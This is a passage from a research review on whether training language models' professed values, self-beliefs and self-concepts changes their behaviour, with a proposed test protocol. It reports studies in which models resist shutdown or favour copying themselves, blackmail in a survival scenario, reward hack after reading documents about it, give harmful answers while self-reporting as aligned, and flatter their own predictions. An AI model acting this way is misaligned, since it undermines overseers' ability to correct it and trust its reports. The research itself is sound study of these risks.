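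The dilemmas are weaker evidence than the game because the models only judged actions in a story. The comparison models also had no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so training on harmless answers might also have caused some of the extra lying. That wouldn't explain the questionnaire scores, which fell below their starting point after training on the opposite answers.

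### Training on a belief about the self

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing models given the same amount of training on opposite beliefs (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*).

They started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy. According to the theory, a few core beliefs people hold about themselves shape how they react to events, what they remember and whether they keep trying. For example, someone who believes he is incapable might conclude from a late bus that he can't plan a journey, and give up sooner on other things too.

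Wu and colleagues chose three such beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. For each belief, they trained ten open models of very different sizes on about 343 brief reactions to everyday events. Another language model had written these reactions from the point of view of someone who held the belief. The events were the same for all six beliefs, and at most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word naming the belief.

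The manipulation check was a questionnaire about 96 everyday situations. Each question had six possible replies, one for each belief. Some questions were about the person's immediate reaction, as in the training. Others were about things the training had not covered, such as what the person would do, what they would remember or why the event happened. On these, models chose the trained belief's reply 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%, or one in six, before training.

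To test behavior, the researchers added an "I don't know" option to factual multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average probability that models gave this option, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly without it.

| Model | Trained on being incapable | Trained on being capable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
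| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

The "incapable" models were about three to six times as likely as the other version to answer "I don't know" to questions they could answer. Without that option, the two versions gave about the same number of correct answers, so the training had not erased what the models knew. The models had not simply picked up the phrase from training either, because training on worthlessness used it about as often and had a smaller effect. "I don't know" appeared in 5 of the reactions written as if the model believed it was worthless and in 4 of those written as if it believed it was incapable.

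How much a user would notice depends on how the model selects its answers. If it selects them at random, weighted by probability, it will answer "I don't know" to roughly 10 to 20 of every 100 questions it could have answered. If it always gives the most probable answer, it might rarely answer "I don't know", because a probability of 10% or 20% is seldom the highest. The comparison also doesn't show whether one version became more likely to give that answer or the other became less likely to.

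Before each test, Wu and colleagues predicted which belief would matter most. They also predicted that models trained on being worthless would be less likely than models trained on being worthy to state a need of their own, such as rest. This held in every set of trained models, with a difference of 7 to 15 points.

The rest of the 17 behavioral measures fit the theory less well. Models trained on any of the negative beliefs were less confident and less trusting. Models trained on positive beliefs were more willing to accept a bad deal in a negotiation, the opposite of the prediction. The training did not change whether models went along with a user's wrong answer. So the theory predicted some specific effects of the professed belief, but many effects look like the results of a generally gloomy or cheerful outlook.

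### Did the belief do it?

Wu and colleagues also trained versions of three models on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events. In all 18 comparisons for each model, the version trained on a belief chose that belief's replies more often than the neutral version did. But the neutral training itself made models choose the "worthy" replies 14 to 24 points more often, so a comparison with untrained models alone would have greatly exaggerated the effect of training on the "worthy" belief.

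Next, the researchers used activation steering to look for a shared source inside the model. They measured how training had changed a model's internal state on the 12 questions about immediate reactions, then added that change to an untrained model. Its answers to the other kinds of questions moved toward the belief. In the most effective settings, they moved 30% to 60% as far as training had moved them.

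This suggests that the different answers share a source, but the steering test covered only the questionnaire, so it doesn't show that the same source makes a model say "I don't know". In Kocielnik and colleagues' steering experiments, directions based on descriptions of risk-takers changed self-reports without changing risk-taking.

Stating the belief in a prompt, with no training, changed behavior in the predicted direction in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B. Training that model on the belief that it was incapable raised the probability of "I don't know" by 16 points compared with training it on the belief that it was capable, but no prompt raised it by more than about 2 points. In Gemma, a prompt describing a person with the belief worked slightly better than training.

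Han and colleagues' study and Wu and colleagues' study differ in more than whether they used training or prompting. Wu and colleagues tested behaviors that a theory links to each specific belief, rather than to a broad trait such as agreeableness. They also measured probabilities, which can reveal a shift too small to change the model's final answer.

The models may not have learned a belief about *themselves*. When the training presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, Llama's questionnaire answers still changed three-quarters as much. The models' judgments about Jordan, who never appeared in training, also changed about as much as their judgments about themselves.

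Llama had also become more likely to give these replies to any question. To correct for this, the researchers measured how likely each reply was after the neutral request "Say something" and subtracted that from its score. Only 6 of the about 22 points remained, and the shift no longer favored the trained belief in particular. A person who answered every question with the same complaint might be expressing a mood or a habit rather than a belief about their own abilities.

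### Training a model on what it is

In *The consciousness cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained models to say they were conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the models then expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for lasting memory and more autonomy. None of this was in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models.

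Chua and colleagues found, though, that the models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. Adopting one professed attitude had led the models to profess several others, but there was much less sign that their conduct had changed.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) combined the same 600 examples of consciousness claims with training on harmful advice. When the consciousness claims came first, the models rated themselves as more misaligned (further from what their developers and users want), but they gave harmful answers about as often as models trained only on the harmful advice.

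When the consciousness claims came second, harmful answers did become less common. But training the models to *deny* consciousness reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so the claim itself probably didn't cause the drop. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both sets of examples may have reinforced the model's usual character as an AI assistant, since both had it reflect on its nature as an AI.

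Ishikawa and colleagues trained five small models with rewards instead of prepared answers. They rewarded humanlike answers to questions such as "Do you fear death?", and trained copies of the same models with the rewards reversed. Almost any extra training seemed to make the models perform worse, and the reversed copies were meant to control for that effect.

Compared with those copies, the humanlike models were better at resisting pressure to agree with a user and less biased when a question gave enough information to answer it, but they were worse at answering questions truthfully. These effects may come from the style of the rewarded answers rather than from the feelings those answers expressed. For example, a model that has learned to state opinions directly may keep its answer under pressure whether or not it claims to fear death.

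Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, used training text that stated no preferences. They trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the process currently running, its whole model family, its goal or its preferences. One version learned that it is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists anywhere, but the training included no statement that this would be bad.

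The researchers then described a proposal to permanently end one of these things. Each version became more likely to reject the proposal when it would end what that version identified with. The researchers also asked whether the model would accept being shut down and replaced by either an identical copy or an unrelated model.

| What "I" refers to | Rejects its end (change in points) | Accepts an identical copy | Accepts an unrelated model |
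|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 84% | 13% |

In 14 of 20 cases, a version became less likely to reject the end of something it did not identify with, so this was not a general rise in self-protection. The version that identified with its weights objected to their deletion but usually accepted a replacement that had the same weights. The version that identified with the running process rejected both replacements, as expected if it took the training literally.

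Some of the choices would matter a great deal if a model acted on them. Untrained models approved making a copy of themselves 15% of the time, while the four versions whose "I" could exist in several places at once approved it 42% to 53% of the time. When asked how to set up a more capable successor, untrained models chose 96% of the time to have it follow its human operator. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose almost half the time to make it a continuation of themselves.

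But all of these were choices between labeled options in hypothetical scenarios. No model had tools or control over anything, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the preferences carried over to other settings. The experiment shows that changing one set of a model's statements can change another, more alarming set. It does not show whether a model that says it would copy itself would try.

### Training on documents about values

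Developers can also train a model on documents about values before they train it to do tasks. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between the first round of training on huge amounts of text and the training that turns the model into an assistant. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues report that the same later training generalized to different values depending on which explanatory documents a model had been trained on first.

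Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on fictional documents about AI systems facing a choice between good and bad behavior. Models trained on stories of well-behaved AIs later picked the better action on about 75% of questions, compared with about 60% for models trained on stories of misbehaving ones.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested these documents on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

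The three versions still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those in the documents, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In chat conversations, the two versions trained on documents behaved about equally well on five of seven tests. The version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs was less likely to blackmail someone in the sixth test, but the version trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better on the seventh, which tested concern for human well-being.

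The three versions of the model showed no overall difference on tests in which they carried out tasks. The version trained on text about well-behaved AIs behaved best on tests of colluding with another AI and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking a long document.

On some chat tests, both versions trained on documents behaved better than the one trained without them. This may mean that training on text about AI safety mattered more than whether the AIs in that text behaved well. OpenAI also suggests that models trained this way may simply have become better at recognizing tests.

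This result is weaker evidence against professed values than it may seem. The documents described AIs in stories, so they may never have done much to change what the model endorsed for itself. Reasoning training then shrank the change they did produce, much as a person's new intention can wear off before they have a chance to act on it. The result does show that developers can't assume an early change in a model's answers will survive later training. The researchers tested only one kind of document on one model, and they note that using more documents, or using them earlier in training, might work better.

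### The name of a value is a poor guide to its effects

Even when training on a value works, other values may change with it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models on examples of following one value at a time, then measured how the models chose in scenarios where two values recommended different actions.

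For each pair of values, the researchers calculated how much of the remaining room for improvement the training had used up:

spread = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The scores run from 0 to 1. If a model supported fairness in 60% of scenarios before training on honesty and in 80% afterward, the spread from honesty to fairness would be (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. When the score falls, the researchers divide the change by the old score instead.

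Training on one value tended to spread further to another when the models' internal states were similar as they followed each value. The correlation was .45, where the highest possible figure was about .89. The similarity of the two values' descriptions had a correlation of only .05 with how far training spread.

These models learned from examples of conduct rather than from statements professing a value, so the results don't show what professing a value does. But they suggest that knowing what we mean by "honesty" or "kindness" helps us little in predicting what else will change when developers train a model on it.

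### Training the conduct and asking about it

A model's self-description could also match its conduct because the conduct shapes the description. Betley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tell me about yourself*. They trained models to write insecure code or make risky decisions, using data that contained no description of these tendencies. Afterwards the models could describe them.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked both measures through two rounds of training. They first trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which also made the models harmful in other ways, and then retrained them on the right answers. The table shows average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

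| | Before | After wrong answers | After right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the worst of ten answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-assessment | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

All three scores rose and fell together, and the correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was .79 across 15 versions of the models. But the retraining mostly restored what the models said about themselves and left much of the harmful behavior in place, so someone who relied on the self-reports would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The largest model recovered best, and its harm score fell to 0.18.

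Weckauff and colleagues found a sharper split when they trained versions of a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful examples. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice identified with a description of a misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the description of a well-behaved AI every time. Yet when asked each question ten times, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

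When shown one of its answers beside an alternative, the model trained on insecure code also identified its harmless answers as its own 97% of the time, but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. On a separate set of self-ratings, however, the scores of all three of these versions moved toward the misaligned end, from 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41. Whether a model's self-description appeared to have changed with its conduct therefore depended partly on how the researchers asked.

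### Training a model to predict itself

If models describe their own behavior inaccurately, developers could train them on facts about it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) first tested how well models could already predict their own behavior. They asked 12 models how often they would, for example, lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then compared the predictions with what the models did.

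When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of .04 with their behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to .24. But asking what AI agents in general would do predicted behavior just as well (.28), and other models' answers about themselves (.35) predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. A model's answer about what it would do therefore seems to be mostly a guess about AI assistants. The guess is also flattering, since models predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI in general.

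The researchers then trained four models on records of how often they had agreed with various kinds of statements. All four became better at predicting their own tendency to agree, but the training also changed that tendency, by amounts ranging from 0.04 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B. The improvement did not carry over consistently to other kinds of behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama partly described its old behavior. Their figures for Llama are evidence against this, because its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behavior (.93) than with the old behavior in its training records (.74). Perhaps Llama's behavior moved toward its description. But Qwen showed the opposite pattern (.85 and .95), and the two correlations were nearly equal for the other two models.

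It is also possible that any further training would have changed the behavior. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on false records, some showing that it agrees more than it really does and others that it agrees less. If each copy's behavior moved toward its own record, the description in the records would be causing some of the change.

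## Is this the right kind of experiment for testing an AI's endorsements?

Training copies of a model on false records of its own behavior would follow the same plan as the experiments Webb and Sheeran pooled. It would change the model's self-description, and the experimenters would then see whether its conduct changed too. The plan suits AI models well because, of the three explanations given earlier for a model that both professes honesty and answers honestly, only one predicts that changing the endorsement will change the answers. As with people, the test needs a manipulation check and a treatment that doesn't change the conduct in some other way.

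The experiment is easier to control with models than with people. Random assignment spreads differences between people, such as bad knees and free evenings, only roughly evenly between two groups. A researcher can copy a model's weights and start with two identical models, so any later difference comes from the training or from chance during it. Random choices such as the order of the examples make even two copies trained on the same text slightly different. The researcher can also ask one copy the same question a thousand times, each time with no memory of its earlier answers.

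### What if the training text teaches the conduct?

To make a model endorse admitting its mistakes, a researcher needs text in which someone endorses doing so, and such text will usually also describe people admitting mistakes. The model may learn to admit mistakes from those descriptions, regardless of what it learns to say it endorses. The only-route condition would then fail, because the text would have changed the model's behavior without going through its endorsement.

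Hu, Wright and colleagues showed in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training a model on descriptions of a behavior can change how often the model does it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as overwriting the test that checks a program. One set of documents described a world in which Anthropic's model Claude often does this, and another described a world in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of it. In the largest model of the main series, training on the first set raised the rate from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%.

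Both sets of documents used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so those words alone can't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. The documents' claims about Claude must have mattered. But these were mainly claims that Claude does or doesn't cheat, which are descriptions, not endorsements. A model can apparently pick up a behavior from a description of what similar models do, without first coming to approve of it.

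Even text that condemns a behavior may teach it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a small Llama model on insecure computer code labeled "do not use". It then wrote insecure code 77% of the time, compared with 83% for a copy that had seen the same kind of code presented as correct and 17% for the untrained model. Every output of the first copy also included the warning, so it had learned the label and the code as a package. A third copy, trained on prose about the security flaws with no code, wrote insecure code 33% of the time. (These rates are all multiples of one in thirty, which suggests a small test. With 30 outputs per copy, 33% against 17% would be ten outputs against five, which could easily be chance.)

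The best reply is to measure this side effect and subtract it. Researchers can train another copy of the model on text that mentions the behavior just as often but doesn't endorse it, and see how much that copy's behavior changes. They can also test a behavior that the training text never describes, as Wu and colleagues did when they trained models on gloomy reactions to late buses and then tested them on factual questions.

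But good mention-only text is hard to write. If it implies that AI models generally admit their mistakes, it may teach the model to do so, as the documents about Claude did. If it is only about medieval monks, it may be too unlike the endorsement text to have the same side effects. It would be wise for the researchers to write two or three versions and check whether the conclusion depends on which one they use.

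### What if only the words changed?

Suppose instead that training greatly strengthens a model's endorsement of honesty but its conduct stays the same. The training may have taught the model a new answer to a question without changing whatever corresponds to a value inside it, so the result wouldn't establish that the model's values fail to govern its conduct. Similarly, if a patient promises to exercise just to end the appointment and then doesn't exercise, his failure isn't evidence that intentions have no effect, because he changed only what he said.

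Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, faced the same problem with factual beliefs. They gave a large Llama model false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and looked for three signs that it had learned more than a sentence:

- Generality: the model uses the fact where nobody mentions it, for example when writing code for a smart oven.
- Robustness: it keeps to the fact when researchers tell it that its training included something false, or when another model argues against the fact over four turns.
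- Internal representation: its internal state when it reads the claim resembles its state when it reads true statements.

With the best of 20 prompts, the model passed the first test but often abandoned the fact when challenged. Models trained on 40,000 invented documents, all set in a world where the fact was true, usually passed all three tests. They did worse with claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

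Researchers can use a stricter manipulation check than a questionnaire. They can reword the questions, argue with the model, look inside it and change its role. Wu and colleagues trained their models with a prompt describing an ordinary person talking to a counselor. When they removed that prompt or replaced it with one describing a helpful assistant, between 44% and 88% of the change in answers remained. Han and colleagues' persona prompts might not have passed a check like this. That is some reason to distrust their null result, but not a strong one, because the prompts about cakes did affect the model's behavior.

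The check on whether an endorsement is real has to rely on the model's answers and internal states, because its conduct is what the experiment tests. Writing code for an oven, for example, is conduct. If researchers count an endorsement as real only when the model acts on it, then every real endorsement affects conduct by definition, and the experiment can have only one result.

Someone could still dismiss any null result by saying that the endorsement didn't go deep enough. But if the endorsement had passed a strict check, they would have to accept that a model can profess a value in new words, in new roles and against counterarguments without the value governing what it does. That would count against asking a model about its values as a way to learn how it behaves, even if its "real" values lie deeper.

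### What about the endorsements a model already has?

If the experiment finds an effect, it shows that an endorsement installed in this way can influence behavior. It doesn't show whether the endorsements a model already has are responsible for its present good behavior, which is what a user usually wants to know. Those endorsements could have no effect even if the installed one does.

The human experiments have the same limit, since persuading someone to start exercising doesn't show why people who already exercise do so. This matters less for a health program, which aims to change people, than for a developer who relies on a model's professed values and hopes they already guide its behavior.

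Agreement between a model's statements and its behavior won't answer the question. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model when the principles it states match its responses to difficult requests. The match improved whether researchers trained the statements or the responses, even for kinds of requests left out of the training. A model's statements and behavior could therefore match equally well whichever of the two had adjusted to the other.

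A natural way to test an existing endorsement, such as a model's endorsement of honesty, is to remove it through training. If the model no longer professes honesty but is as honest as before, its honesty doesn't depend on the endorsement. If it becomes less honest, and comparable training that leaves the endorsement in place doesn't have this effect, the endorsement was probably contributing to its honesty.

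Wu and colleagues tried something like this with the beliefs they had installed. They identified the part of the weight change specific to one belief and removed it. Before the removal, when Llama-3.1-8B chose a reply with the same emotional tone as its trained belief, the reply expressed that exact belief 51% of the time (chance would be 33%). After the removal, it did so 45% of the time. Removing the part specific to a different belief hardly changed the original rate. So researchers can target one belief, but this attempt only partly removed it. Wu and colleagues also knew exactly which training had installed the belief, and they tested questionnaire answers, not behavior. An endorsement that a model acquired along with everything else in its original training would be much harder to isolate.

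Removing the endorsement can also mislead if something else takes over, as a backup gene can when another gene is disabled. The AI's honest conduct would then continue, even though the endorsement may have been causing it until then. Still, if honest conduct can survive the loss of the endorsement, asking an AI whether it endorses honesty is a poor way to check whether it behaves honestly.

### Why human effect sizes are no pass mark

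An AI model's d is hard to compare with Webb and Sheeran's 0.36 because d depends on the standard deviation, which researchers partly choose when they test a model. The standard deviation varies with the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Suppose training raises an average endorsement from 4.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. With the same training and weights, d is 2.0 if a low temperature gives a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.5 if a high temperature gives 0.8.

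The same goes for correlations. The average of .40 that Kocielnik and colleagues describe as reaching the human level might have been higher or lower with a different mix of settings.

Experiments on models also make it easy to overstate how much data there is. Asking one trained copy ten thousand questions can measure its behavior precisely, but it can't show whether a second copy would behave differently. For the largest Gemma model that Wu and colleagues trained, the 95% confidence interval for the shift in answers was 18.6 to 27.4 points when they allowed only for the choice of questions. When they also allowed for differences between the six trained copies, the interval was more than twice as wide, from 12.4 to 32.9 points.

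The experiment itself can provide a better standard. Researchers can report changes in percentage points, count each trained copy as one case, and compare the effect of endorsement training with that of training the same model directly on the behavior.

### An adapted protocol

Together, these replies suggest a version of the human experiments for AI models, illustrated here with the endorsement "I tell users about errors in my own work."

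1. Choose a specific behavior that matches the endorsement. In this case, the model discovers while programming that its own earlier change introduced a bug, and the test is whether its final report mentions this. An endorsement such as "I value honesty" would be too broad.
2. Write down the predictions and the analysis before training anything. Reblitz-Richardson did this before writing any scenarios and dated every later change to the plan.
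3. Train copies of one model on equal amounts of four kinds of text: text that endorses reporting one's errors, neutral text in a similar style, text that mentions people reporting errors without endorsing it, and direct examples of the tested behavior. The last is the positive control.
4. Keep the tested behavior out of the first three kinds of text. They can discuss a wrong date or a misread recipe, but not a bug in a program.
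5. Measure endorsement and conduct in separate conversations, and check the endorsement in several wordings and roles.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds and several models.
7. Take a model that already professes the endorsement, remove it, and see whether the conduct stops. Removal needs its own neutral and mention-only comparisons, since text that argues against reporting errors may teach a model to hide them.

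Step 4 is a weaker safeguard than it looks. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that a first round of training can link two behaviors while producing little or none of either. Training the models on one behavior, such as naming the owl as their favorite animal, then made the other appear too. Without the first round, only the trained behavior increased. A model's original training may likewise have linked admitting a wrong date with admitting a bug. The endorsement text could then increase bug reports even if the endorsement itself does nothing. The mention-only text should trigger much the same link, which is another reason to include it.

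### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The percentages are averages over several copies of one model.

| Training text | Endorses reporting its errors | Reports its own bug |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 30% |
| Mentions reporting errors | 55% | 38% |
| Endorses reporting errors | 90% | 42% |
| Examples of reporting bugs | 70% | 80% |

Compared with neutral training, endorsement training raises the endorsement by 40 points and the conduct by 12. Dividing one by the other gives a naive estimate of the endorsement's effect:

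12 ÷ 40 = 0.30

But mention-only training raised the conduct by 8 points while raising the endorsement by only 5. The corrected estimate compares endorsement training with mention-only training:

(12 − 8) ÷ (40 − 5) = 4 ÷ 35 = 0.11

So 10 extra points of endorsement produce 1 extra point of conduct, not 3. On this estimate, the 40-point rise in endorsement produced about 4.6 of the 12 extra points of conduct (40 × 0.114), and other effects of the text produced the remaining 7.4. The positive control raised the conduct by 50 points, so the test could detect a large change.

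This calculation is the same as the earlier one with Webb and Sheeran's 47 tests and 15 comparison studies, except that it compares copies of one model that differ only in their training text and random variation.

The corrected estimate of 0.11 still assumes that the two kinds of text have the same side effects. It is too high if the endorsement text describes error reports more vividly, and too low if the mention-only text suggests that AI models usually report their errors.

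The estimate also depends on a difference of only 4 points. Suppose that conduct has a standard deviation of 4 points among copies trained on the same text with different seeds. With five copies per kind of text, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 10, so the endorsement may have no effect. With 20 copies per kind, it runs from about 1 to 7.

Step 7 could then give a different result. Suppose a released model reports its own bugs 60% of the time. After researchers remove its endorsement, it reports them 20% of the time, while a copy given the mention-only version of that training still reports them 55% of the time. The existing endorsement would then affect behavior far more than the newly installed one did, perhaps because the original training tied it to conduct in ways that a few thousand new documents did not.

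### Changing the state and keeping the words

The protocol uses text to change endorsements, and it is hard to prevent that text from having other effects. Activation steering needs no added text. Berg and Kaiser (2026) used it in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* to separate the effect of a model's words from the effect of the state behind them.

A model wrote short passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While it was processing one of them, the researchers steered it along a direction associated with good or bad feelings. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would like to continue in. It tended to choose the zone with the more positive steering, but perhaps only because the steering had made the passages about that zone more cheerful.

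In a second version, the model therefore wrote all the passages without steering. The researchers steered the model only while it reread the passages about one zone, which changed the stored computations it uses to write its next words. The text was identical in all conditions, but the steering still affected the choice. Random directions and directions for unrelated ideas, such as large and small, had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models.

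An experiment on people can't keep every word the same and change only the state a person is in when they read or hear it. A similar test of an AI's endorsement would keep the sentence "I tell users about errors in my own work" in the conversation and vary the state in which the model processed it. If the model's behavior changed, the sentence alone couldn't explain the change.

Researchers can also compare saved versions of one model from different stages of its training, but they can't go back and test a person as they were before they acquired a value. In the one model Berg and Kaiser checked, the hidden effect was nearly absent before the training stage that taught the model to favor better answers over worse ones.

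It is harder to know what the steering changed. Steering passages about visits by someone called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about the model's own visits did. It also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had visited neither zone, would choose. So the steering seems to have made the zone itself look good, rather than recording how the model had felt there. Without Maya and Sam, the experiment could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

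*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) applies steering to something closer to an endorsement, namely which of two values should win when they conflict. For example, helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict when someone wants help removing a wasp nest without a professional. Steering along directions for such conflicts shifted models' responses, even when the researchers derived the direction for one pair of values from other pairs. This shows that a state inside the model affects how it settles conflicts, but not that the same state produces its professed priorities. To find out, researchers would also have to ask the steered model about its priorities.

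### Deleting a reason

When a model reasons in writing before it acts, the reasoning often includes a motive. Researchers can delete that motive, let the model continue from that point, and repeat the run a hundred times, which is impossible with a person's thought in the middle of a decision.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in a story that gives an AI system an opportunity for blackmail. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first, and then blackmailed someone. The researchers removed such sentences and had the models continue, repeating this until the idea stopped coming back. This hardly changed the models' decisions, whereas sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The stated motive therefore looks more like a justification than a cause.

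That conclusion concerns only the statement, however, and a motive may affect a model's behavior without appearing in the text. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favored a certain wrong answer. This made the model more likely to give that answer, even when its reasoning never mentioned the professor.

The result also depends on how researchers edit the text. Handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted to discourage blackmail had little effect on average. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. Models often ignored or soon overrode sentences that didn't fit what they were writing.

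Editing a model's written steps can also exaggerate how much the model relies on them. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had a small model look up a chain of made-up facts and write down each step. When they changed a step in the text, the final answer changed as predicted 88% of the time. When they left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal activity at that step, it changed as predicted 77% of the time. They conclude that text editing overstates this reliance, since a model may follow an altered transcript simply because it rereads it. But replacing the internal activity for the original fact worked only 83% of the time, so perhaps half of the gap reflects the limits of the replacement method.

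Both problems affect any test based on inserted text. *RFEval* (2026), for example, counts a model's reasoning as influential if inserting contrary reasoning changes either the model's answer or the position it then argues for. A model could fail that test by ignoring a clumsy insertion, or pass it by following text it would never have written.

### Testing for intention without asking

The last alternative doesn't use the model's statements. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an intention by what would make the action pointless. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

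In simplified form, an agent intends an outcome of its action if

value of acting ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

Say that Alice values growth at 5 and watering itself at −1. Watering is then worth 4 in total, and not watering is worth 0. If growth were guaranteed, not watering would be worth 5, which is at least as good as watering, so she intends the growth. Watering also wets the floor, which she doesn't care about. If a wet floor were guaranteed, not watering would still be worth 0, so she doesn't intend to wet the floor. To cover people who act for several reasons, the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good.

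Nobody knows how much an AI system values different outcomes, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs only behavior, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and sees whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses what best serves its goals, no matter how its surroundings change, and if it acts differently only when doing so serves those goals better.

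They apply the test to a program trained to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When earlier researchers put the coin directly in front of this program, it carried on to the end of the level. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin within reach. Only the second program intended to get the coin, although both would have seemed to be going for it in the original game.

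The test works on language models too. A user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. It told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that the first answer was meant to get him to seek help.

Researchers could supplement the protocol by telling the model that an automatic system will inform the user of any bug. If the model then stops mentioning its own bugs, it was probably trying to inform the user, as its endorsement implies. If it still mentions them, it may be following a rule or a habit. Neither result would show that the endorsement causes the conduct, but the second would show that the endorsement misdescribes the conduct's purpose.

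Like other treatments, the sentence that guarantees an outcome can have unintended effects. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.
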